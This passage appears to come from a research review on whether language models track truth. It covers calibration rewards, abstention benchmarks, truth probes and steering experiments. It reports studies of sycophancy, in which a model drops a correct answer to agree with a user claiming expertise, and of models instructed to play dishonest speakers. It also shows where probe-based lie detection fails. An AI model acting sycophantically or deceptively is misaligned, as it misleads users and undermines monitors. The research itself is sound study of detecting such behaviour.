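Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot increase its expected reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, even though such answers are perfectly calibrated. A model that reports its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1−p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.25, while a deliberately wrong one has an expected reward of 0.

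Some proper scoring rules can make this formula favor deliberately wrong answers. With the logarithmic score, for example, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a known falsehood stated with zero confidence would earn 0. *RL-ARC* (2026), a successor to RLCR, keeps the reward based on the Brier score.

### Calibration without discernment

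Good calibration does not by itself show that a system's confidence distinguishes true answers from false ones. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. The first attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. The second attaches 90% to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first system's confidence is the same for true and false answers, so it can't help a user decide which answers to trust.

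A separate measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the second scores 0.81. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, is 0.24 for the first system and 0.15 for the second.

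The distinction affects how to read the results of Damani and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For the calibration error in the table, answers are sorted into ten groups by stated confidence, and the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers is averaged across the groups. The last row is a hypothetical comparison calculated for this report.

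| Source of the confidence | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Model trained on correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Same model, confidence read by a probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Same model, average probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Model trained with RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
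| Hypothetical model that always states 63% | 63.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Training on correctness alone made the stated confidence useless, since the scores in the second row match those of a model that claims certainty about every answer. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, the paper's headline result, but the hypothetical model's error is even lower, although it doesn't distinguish between answers at all. The probe's low calibration error is similarly unimpressive, since its Brier score is no better than the hypothetical model's.

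The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is the evidence that RLCR taught discernment. The improvement is real but limited, since the model's Brier score is only about a tenth lower than if it had stated its average accuracy every time. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, AUROC was still 0.68, but the calibration error rose to 0.21.

The fourth row shows that the model trained only on correctness already contained information about its reliability. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, although they were far too high overall. On unfamiliar questions, their AUROC fell to 0.60, and RLCR did better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is an early source for the idea that models contain such information. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses this information by treating the average token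 probability as the model's confidence and training the model to decline when uncertain.

### How often released models decline

The experiments showing what a reward can do used small research models, so they do not establish how commercial chatbots behave. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13.

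Scores have risen since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A comparison with 2025 therefore probably understates the improvement.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions answered wrongly among those not answered correctly. Any two of the three figures are enough to calculate the percentages of questions that a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and did not answer. The table gives approximate values for these percentages. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a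 news item, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in October, but when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but had a better net score because it declined far more often. Training models to admit ignorance has therefore had very uneven effects, even among the best models.

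A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the very small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

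However, there is good reason to think that Gemini 4 Carbon's refusals were selective. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time. If it had declined at random, it would have gotten about 93% of all the questions right by answering every one, but the best score of any model was 68%. So Carbon must mostly have declined questions that it would have answered wrongly.

Developers report similar tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of hard factual questions that the model answered without web access. It answered 60.1% correctly and 27.0% incorrectly, and said it was unsure on the other 12.9%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds, the same proportion as Claude Fable 5.1 on the other test.

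Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it used a table of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. It is harder to make a model that declines selectively while still answering a wide range of questions.

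### What "I don't know" depends on

Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 had replied "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday. It would presumably have given the same reply if he had been born in March instead of autumn. The reply depends on how likely the model is to be right, which is a fact about the model and its training. A critic could therefore accept all the results on abstention and still object that the training has made models sensitive to their own reliability but no more sensitive than before to birthdays or anything else in the world.

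But reliability is the probability that an answer is true, so a system that can tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones can also, to that extent, tell its true answers from its false ones. If the two imaginary systems each give an answer only when their confidence exceeds 75%, the second gives 45 of its 60 true answers (75%) and 5 of its 40 false ones (12.5%), so the truth of an answer makes a large difference to whether that system gives it. The first system withholds everything at this threshold and would give everything at a threshold of 50%, so truth makes no difference to what it says in either case. Sensitivity to one's own reliability is therefore part of truth-sensitivity, provided that the system's confidence varies from one answer to the next according to how likely each is to be true, which good calibration on average does not guarantee.

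Declining to answer is only part of truth-sensitivity, because it cannot make a model's remaining answers depend on the facts. A weather station might blank its display when ice covers the sensor. The blank display does not show whether it is raining, but it prevents the station from showing readings that would be the same in any weather. The readings it still shows depend on the weather because the sensor works. If someone had painted "dry" on the display, blanking it from time to time would not make the remaining readings depend on the weather.

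A model might learn to judge its reliability by how well known the subject is, declining questions about obscure people and answering questions about famous ones. Since errors are most common for facts that appear rarely in the training text, this habit would separate true answers from false ones fairly well, even if the model never assessed the particular claim. It would still withhold correct answers about obscure people and repeat false stories about famous ones. The arithmetic test suggests that training with a three-valued reward teaches more than a crude habit of refusing, but it doesn't rule out reliance on cues like obscurity. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to equally obscure questions, or find the internal features that produce "I don't know" and alter them.

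A model that accurately judged how well its training text supports an answer could still repeat widespread errors. If most of the text claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model may assign that answer a high probability and give it every time. Checks based on token probability or on agreement between answers would then miss the error. Training against reference answers can lower a model's confidence in the misconceptions that the training questions cover. To catch the others, a model would need information about whether a claim is true that is separate from how often people repeat it.

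## What internal representations of truth encode

The objection's second premise is that models have internal states that vary with whether a statement is true. Researchers look for these states with probes, mostly in open models, whose internal activity anyone can record. Some probes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. It is harder to establish whether they detect truth or something that usually goes with it.

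### How a probe finds a truth direction

To build a probe, researchers label statements as true or false and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer, they record the list of numbers the model computes for a token at or near the end of the statement. They use a token near the end because a token's numbers can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the list contains 4,096 numbers. The researchers fit the probe to predict the labels from these numbers alone, then test it on new statements.

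The difference-of-means probe is one of the simplest. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and four statements produced the following invented values.

| Statement | Label | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (2, 4) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | True | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) |
| Tokyo is in France | False | (−2, −4) |

The true statements have an average of (1.5, 3) and the false ones an average of (−1.5, −3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the truth direction:

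$$\theta = (1.5,\ 3) - (-1.5,\ -3) = (3,\ 6)$$

To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each number the statement produces by the matching number in θ and adds the results. If "Rome is in Italy" produces (1, 3), its score is 3 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 21. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative, so the separating line runs through the points that score zero.

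The direction reflects every difference between the two groups of statements, and truth may not be the only one. Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how closely texts associate the city with the country. "Rome is not in Italy" is false but names a closely associated pair, so it might produce (−1, 3). Its score is −3 + 18 = 15, so the probe classifies it as true. "Rome is not in Japan" might produce (1, −3), which scores −15, so the probe classifies a true statement as false. The probe, which is perfect on statements without "not", misclassifies every statement that contains it.

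Adding negated versions of the four statements to the training data would solve the problem. In those versions, a true statement has a positive first number and a negative second one, so the second number averages out and θ becomes (3, 0). The new probe would classify every statement correctly. The model's activity already contained the information about truth, but the first probe relied mostly on association.

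### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained a small neural network on the model's internal activity for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that the probe could not succeed by learning about a single subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA-30b, a larger model. Depending on the layer, their probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of the statements about science and 69% to 79% of those about elements, compared with about 50% for guessing.

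A probe trained on labels may learn the opinions of the people who wrote them. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and training makes this loss as small as possible:

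$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,\ p^-)^2$$

Here p⁺ is the output for the statement without "not" and p⁻ is the output for its negation. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. The second term penalises pairs of outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues found a direction that reflected whether statements were true even when the model gave the wrong answer, according to the summary in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). But any property that differs within every pair of statements can satisfy the formula, not just truth. For example, a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to remove this cue by rescaling the activity for the two groups separately. When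 Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to their own statements, the probes consistently learned to detect "not" despite the rescaling.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, which followed fixed templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and were easy enough that the models very probably had the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark plotted each statement along the two directions in which the models' activity varied most. In the larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups, even though the plotting method used no labels. Difference-of-means probes transferred to new kinds of statement as well as more complicated probes did.

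The separation became more general as models grew. In LLaMA-2-13B, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite truth directions, so a probe for one would have misclassified the other. In LLaMA-2-70B, a common direction separated true from false statements of both kinds. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a sentence and larger ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise reports that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models.

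### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether their versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probes could handle simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across the three late layers they examined. About half of the negated statements were true.

| Training and test data | Science (% correct) | Companies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
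| Trained on other topics, tested on original statements | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Trained on other topics, tested on negated statements | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Same test, with the original statements and negations from the other topic added to training | 53–60 | 57–63 |

Five of the six probes in the second row did worse than chance. Even the probes in the last row, which were trained on the original statements with their labels and hundreds of other negations, did only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

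Later work supports their conclusion about the probes but suggests that the models do represent the truth of negated statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), and these separated true from false as well as probes for the original statements did. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the earlier failure with two directions, much like those in the worked example. True statements lie on the same side of false ones along one direction whether or not they contain "not", but they switch sides along the other when they do.

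In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed both directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and measured success with AUROC, this time comparing the scores of true and false statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they ranked negated statements correctly too.

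The balance between the two directions shifted along with this. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the constant direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the constant direction explained more. A probe from an early layer can therefore look excellent while detecting something that the model has yet to combine with "not".

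This does not fully explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who probed the end of a 60-layer model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests as one possible reason that information about truth can again become hard for a linear probe to separate in later layers. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not linear, so the cause remains unclear.

### Rewording and harder questions

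A state that encodes the truth of a claim should not depend much on how someone words it. Haller and colleagues tested this by altering statements without changing the facts at issue. They added typos and stray punctuation, inserted negations, put the words in the order used by the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version looked to the model by its perplexity:

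$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

N is the number of tokens, and each P is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. For models whose training text is public, statements with low perplexity contained word sequences that were more common in that text.

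Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of the data, more than 2,000 in all, so a decline in performance could not result from applying an old probe to unfamiliar sentences. The AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and fell as the statements became more unusual. The same happened when the researchers skipped the probe and asked the model whether each statement was true. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly as for the whole set.

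Separation hardly weakened in Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and weakened fastest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the ten models. This fits poorly with the suggestion that larger models represent truth more abstractly, though a model can have a more general truth direction for clean sentences and still lose it when the sentences contain typos.

Haller and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's internal states vary with wording as well as with truth, and that high scores on tidy sentences overstate how reliably the model separates true claims from false ones in ordinary use. They conclude that truth representations rely on a superficial resemblance to the training text, but some of their own results complicate this. Translation sharply weakened the separation between true and false statements without making the statements look more unusual to the model, and the separation was not consistently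 more robust for subjects that seemed better represented in the training text. Typos may also make it harder to work out what a sentence claims, which would lower a person's score as well.

Truth directions also weaken when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts with statements that require the model to compute and keep track of intermediate results, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". True and false statements of this kind separated later in the network than simple facts did, and less reliably as the number of steps grew. When the list had only two cities, they separated as early as simple facts, probably because the model could check each city on its own without counting.

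The probes also found different directions when Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether a statement was correct, and in some cases these directions transferred better to simple facts. Their models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and had to process each statement without writing out any reasoning. In such models, a truth direction seems to encode mainly whether a statement matches a fact the model can recall.

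### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements classifies every sentence as one or the other, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tried several standard probes on sixteen open models and added a procedure that allowed a "neither" result when a probe was uncertain. The probes still often classified these sentences as true or false with high confidence. Standard probes also produced confident classifications after the words "the city of", before there was any claim to classify.

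Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three probes to separate true statements, false statements and sentences about invented things, each from the other two. They combined the probes and applied them to every token, not only the last. The combined probe was more accurate than the standard ones and transferred better between topics.

The cosine similarity between the directions for "true" and "false" was above −1, the value it would have if truth and falsity were opposite ends of a single line. A low score for truth therefore doesn't mean that the model represents the statement as false, since the model may represent no support for either answer. A model could use such a state to decide when to say "I don't know". But the test sentences contained names that appear nowhere in the training text, so the third probe may simply detect unfamiliar words.

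Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used similar sentences to test how stable the boundary around true statements is. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the sentences about invented things as true, retrained the probe on the same model activity and counted how many of its judgements changed. If true statements lay far from the others, the boundary could move to include the invented ones with little effect on how the probe judged the rest.

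In the worst case, word definitions, up to 40% of the judgements changed. Dies and colleagues also relabelled statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which never changed more than 8.2% of judgements. The amount of data explains at most part of the difference. For word definitions, the 3,500 sentences about invented things outnumbered the 2,469 true ones, so relabelling them greatly changed the "true" group. But relabelling the 2,448 fictional definitions had a much smaller effect, even though there were almost as many of them as true ones.

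The models' activity separates fact from familiar fiction better than from unfamiliar claims. This is a problem for using probes to catch fabrications, because a made-up drug or court case is more like the invented cities than like Bikini Bottom. A probe may give it a confident score that reflects neither truth nor falsity.

### Truth, plausibility, common belief or the expected answer

A successful probe might detect truth, or it might detect whether a statement sounds plausible, whether most texts agree with it, or whether a particular speaker would affirm it. Levinstein and Herrmann give a longer list, which includes whether a statement is commonly believed, whether scientists accept it, and whether it is both true and easy to verify online. They point out that a probe for any property on their list would have scored well on their original test statements.

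More data of the same kind would not help. Researchers can label a statement only if they are confident that it is true or false, and most such statements are also uncontroversial. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" as examples of claims that are too vague or disputed to label. To find out what a probe detects, researchers need statements that have some of the possible properties but not others.

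Plausibility is the easiest rival explanation to test, because a model's own probabilities measure how likely a sentence is. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used these probabilities to rank true and false statements in eight languages. In English, text likelihood alone gave an AUROC of about 0.72. Comparing each statement's likelihood after a description of factual text with its likelihood after a description of non-factual text raised this to 0.78. The improved method scored only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. Plausibility therefore partly separates true statements from false ones, but in English it falls well short of the 0.96 that Haller and colleagues obtained with probes on similar statements. The comparison is rough, since the probes were trained on labelled examples and the models may have differed.

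Negated statements better distinguish truth from plausibility because their plausible ending is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities, −0.63 for negated ones, and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish. A probe that detected only plausibility would therefore tend to misjudge negated statements. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on ordinary statements misjudge them in the early layers but not in the middle ones, which is good evidence that the middle layers encode something other than how likely the sentence is.

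The probe could still be detecting common belief instead of truth, since everyone agrees that Paris is not in Australia. Testing probes on common misconceptions can distinguish the two. Haller and colleagues used datasets including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular errors. On every original dataset, their probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.75. So the activity of Llama 3.1 8B contains information that distinguishes many misconceptions from the facts.

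There are two reasons for caution. Haller and colleagues trained these probes on labelled answers to the same kind of question, so the probes may have learned the typical style of corrections to popular errors. And people have written at length about famous misconceptions, so a probe that detected what careful writers say would also do well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* states that its own probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers would need claims that experts had wrong when the model was trained and have since corrected. A model trained only on the old view would be unlikely to represent it as false.

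The last rival reading concerns what a speaker would say in a given situation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and whether behaviour was ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. This suggests the model's activity has something in common across very different subjects.

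They then placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. This instruction makes false statements the expected ones, so the researchers counted true statements as violations. On these labels, a probe that detected the expected answer would have an AUROC near 1, and a probe that detected truth would have one near 0. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which fits neither case. The instruction seems to have disrupted the pattern the probes relied on.

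Some information about truth remained despite the instruction, however. A probe trained on the role-playing statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary ones, which is well below chance, and reversing its judgements would give 0.72. The probe had apparently learned something about which statements were false by learning to recognise what a dishonest person would say.

Ying and colleagues also collected cases of sycophancy. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. Probes for ordinary truth barely detected when the model had abandoned its first answer to agree with the user, again with an AUROC of about 0.55. The labels recorded whether the model had changed its answer, which is not quite the same as whether the new answer was false, but a probe that fails on these cases cannot serve as a general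 lie detector.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the data, it worked well in every setting. They conclude that some of a model's truth directions apply to one subject and others to all. On this view, a general direction could exist even though narrower probes fail. But a probe trained on many settings can also combine several narrow cues, so its success does not establish that the model has a single representation of truth.

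*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly concludes that a probe trained only on cases where the model follows its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer those instructions prescribe. The probe can pass every test on cases of the same kind, then fail when the truth and the prescribed answer differ, even though another probe could still recover the truth from the same activity.

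A probe's accuracy may also reflect the skill of the people who fitted it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't use them when he invests. For the same reason, a probe's output doesn't measure the model's own confidence.

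### Whether predicting text can produce a truth-tracking state

Pretraining can produce a state that tracks truth only if that state helps the model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system may need to track the truth to achieve some other goal, and that we need experiments to find out whether language models do. A plausible reason they might is that people who write about the same world tend to agree on the facts, while their mistakes vary more. A model that represents which claims fit together can use a few facts to predict many different texts, including texts on subjects it has rarely seen.

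But the next token also depends on who is writing. A document that praises the view of the Great Wall of China from the Moon will probably repeat the error, while an article about popular myths will probably correct it. Predicting both texts well requires information about what people generally accept and what each writer would say. A model trained this way might well represent both kinds of information, and an instruction to play a dishonest person might then change how information about truth appears in its activity. That would fit the results of Ying and colleagues, though they did not test this explanation.

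Ying and colleagues found truth directions of some kind in models that had received no post-training, which is direct evidence that pretraining is enough to create them. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic answers somewhat better in the pretrained version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Post-training had moved the representation of sycophantic answers further from that of other falsehoods. So someone making the objection can claim that models have states that vary with the truth of simple, well-documented statements, and that these states do not depend on factuality training.

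It is less clear that learning to predict text would give a model an internal state that disagrees with that text. If nearly every text repeats an error, marking the error as false does little to improve prediction. The text may still contain the facts needed to correct the error. A model could in principle use the width of the Great Wall and the distance to the Moon to work out that nobody could see the wall from there. But this requires several steps of calculation, and Poulis and colleagues found truth directions least reliable for such calculations.

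## Whether internal truth representations steer what the model says

A probe is a program outside the model. It can show that the model's activity contains information about truth, but the objection's third premise requires the model itself to use that information when it answers.

A state can be easy to read and still have no effect on the model's answer, because later layers may not use it. In the earlier two-number example, the first number tracked truth and the second tracked how closely texts associate a city with a country. If later layers used only the second number, the model would give whichever answer had the closer association. A probe could still read the first number perfectly, but changing that number would not change the answer.

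### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet before it is useful to call it a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state matches the facts on claims that the model had a good chance to learn.
- Coherence: the state fits together across related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, give the same result when someone rewords the claim, and extend to claims joined with "and".
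- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model relies on the state, along with other information, to work out what to output.

The probing experiments provide evidence about accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Truth directions do well on accuracy for simple statements, but their results on coherence and uniformity are mixed. Even an internal state that met all three criteria perfectly could have no effect on what the model says, so the third premise depends on whether the model uses that state to produce its output.

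Herrmann and Levinstein describe an imagined test of whether a model uses its internal representations of truth. A user about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state.

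It is harder to test whether a model uses its representations of truth than whether it uses its representations of grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they can predict that "is" will become more likely as the next word. Truth allows no such simple prediction, because an honest speaker and a liar both keep track of it but do opposite things with it. A model that used its truth states to produce falsehoods would escape Frankfurt's charge, as his liar does, but it would not have the concern for truth that the objection requires. Defending the objection therefore requires evidence that these states make the model's answers more likely to be true.

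### Shifting the state while a model judges statements

Marks and Tegmark used an intervention called patching to find where in the model to look for activity that affects its true-or-false answers. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with Toronto in place of Chicago and recorded the model's activity at every token and layer. Then they reran the Chicago version, replacing the activity at one token and layer with the recording from the Toronto version, and let the later layers continue. If the replacement made TRUE more likely, activity at that point affected the answer.

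Three groups of locations mattered. The first was at the name of the city, where the activity probably encoded which city it was. The second was at the end of the statement, including the full stop. The third was at the end of the whole prompt, where the activity already encoded the word the model was about to produce. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activity at the end of the statement stored whether it was true, and looked for a truth direction there.

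Steering is a simpler intervention, which adds the truth direction to the activity instead of copying activity from another run. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, steered small open models while they labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. They found the difference-of-means direction t, then changed the activity h at the same layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda t$$

Setting λ to 1 pushes the model towards TRUE, and setting it to −1 pushes it towards FALSE. To measure the result for false statements, Du and colleagues took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE and averaged it over the statements. If D is this average before the intervention and D̃ is the average afterwards, the effect is

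$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde{D} - D}{1 - D}$$

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model came to assign probability 1 to TRUE for every false statement. If D starts at −0.8, meaning that the model strongly favours FALSE for these statements, and steering raises it to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8. A matching formula covers true statements steered towards FALSE.

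Du and colleagues found the direction using five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the effects ranged from 0.62 for general facts to 0.88 for the locations of cities. So a direction found on other subjects was often enough to reverse the model's answer.

These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence for the objection than they seem. The model was grading statements, which users rarely ask a chatbot to do. Du and colleagues also took the direction from the last token of the prompt, where activity in the patching experiment already encoded the coming answer. Steering there may partly change which word the model produces without changing what it represents about the city.

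A truth direction may also capture features other than truth. In the two-number example, the difference-of-means direction was (3, 6), so adding it to the activity changes the association number twice as much as the truth number. If the later layers used only the association number, steering would still change the answer, and researchers might wrongly attribute the change to the truth number. Using both negated and ordinary statements to find the direction would reduce this risk.

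### Effects on ordinary answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether truth directions affect how a model completes a statement. They gave each of their sixteen models the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activity at the last token. They then measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The random ending serves as a control because a shift can make many words more or less likely at once.

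Suppose a push towards "true" raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.3 and that of the random ending by 0.1, and the opposite push lowers them by the same amounts. The difference between the two pushes is 0.6 for "Latvia" and 0.2 for the random ending, so 0.4 of the effect is specific to the correct answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided such differences by the typical unexplained variation in their measurements to compare models.

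Averaged over all the models and three subjects, the effect was 0.44 for the direction from the paper's own method and 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. The method of Bürger and colleagues scored 0.41 even though its probe transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can be effective for steering even if it is unreliable for detecting truth. These averages ignore the sign of each effect. They show how much more the shift affected correct endings than random ones, but do not by themselves show that shifting towards "true" made the correct endings more likely.

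The weak result for difference of means is surprising, because Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions affected the model's judgments more than directions from the other probes they tried. But the two experiments compared different sets of methods and measured different behaviour. A direction that strongly affects how a model judges a finished statement may have little effect on how it completes one.

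Ying and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary question answering. They used 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured how the log probability of the correct answer changed relative to that of the wrong one.

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by only 0.05 on average. A correct answer that was three times as likely as the wrong one would become about 3.15 times as likely. The general direction, which separated true from false across all the data, lowered this difference by 0.07, and a direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

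Steering had the largest effect when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to none when it favoured the wrong one. It therefore made the model somewhat more confident in answers that it would probably have got right anyway, but did little to correct errors. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower directions, and that only those affect the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

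The objection would be simplest to defend if a single state tracked truth and guided answers on every subject. The general direction tracks truth but does not guide answers on every subject. However, Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, and a set of narrower states that each guide answers on one subject would still support the third premise.

Changing one truth direction may have little effect on a model's answers even if the model makes substantial use of truth, because it could carry the same information in other directions. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another that each separated true from false in every kind of data they tested.

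Steering also depends on a direction keeping its meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it may not. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B to basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some of the examples followed an announcement that it was "opposite day", when the expected answer is the false one. They included these examples to try to make the direction follow the facts instead of the expected answer.

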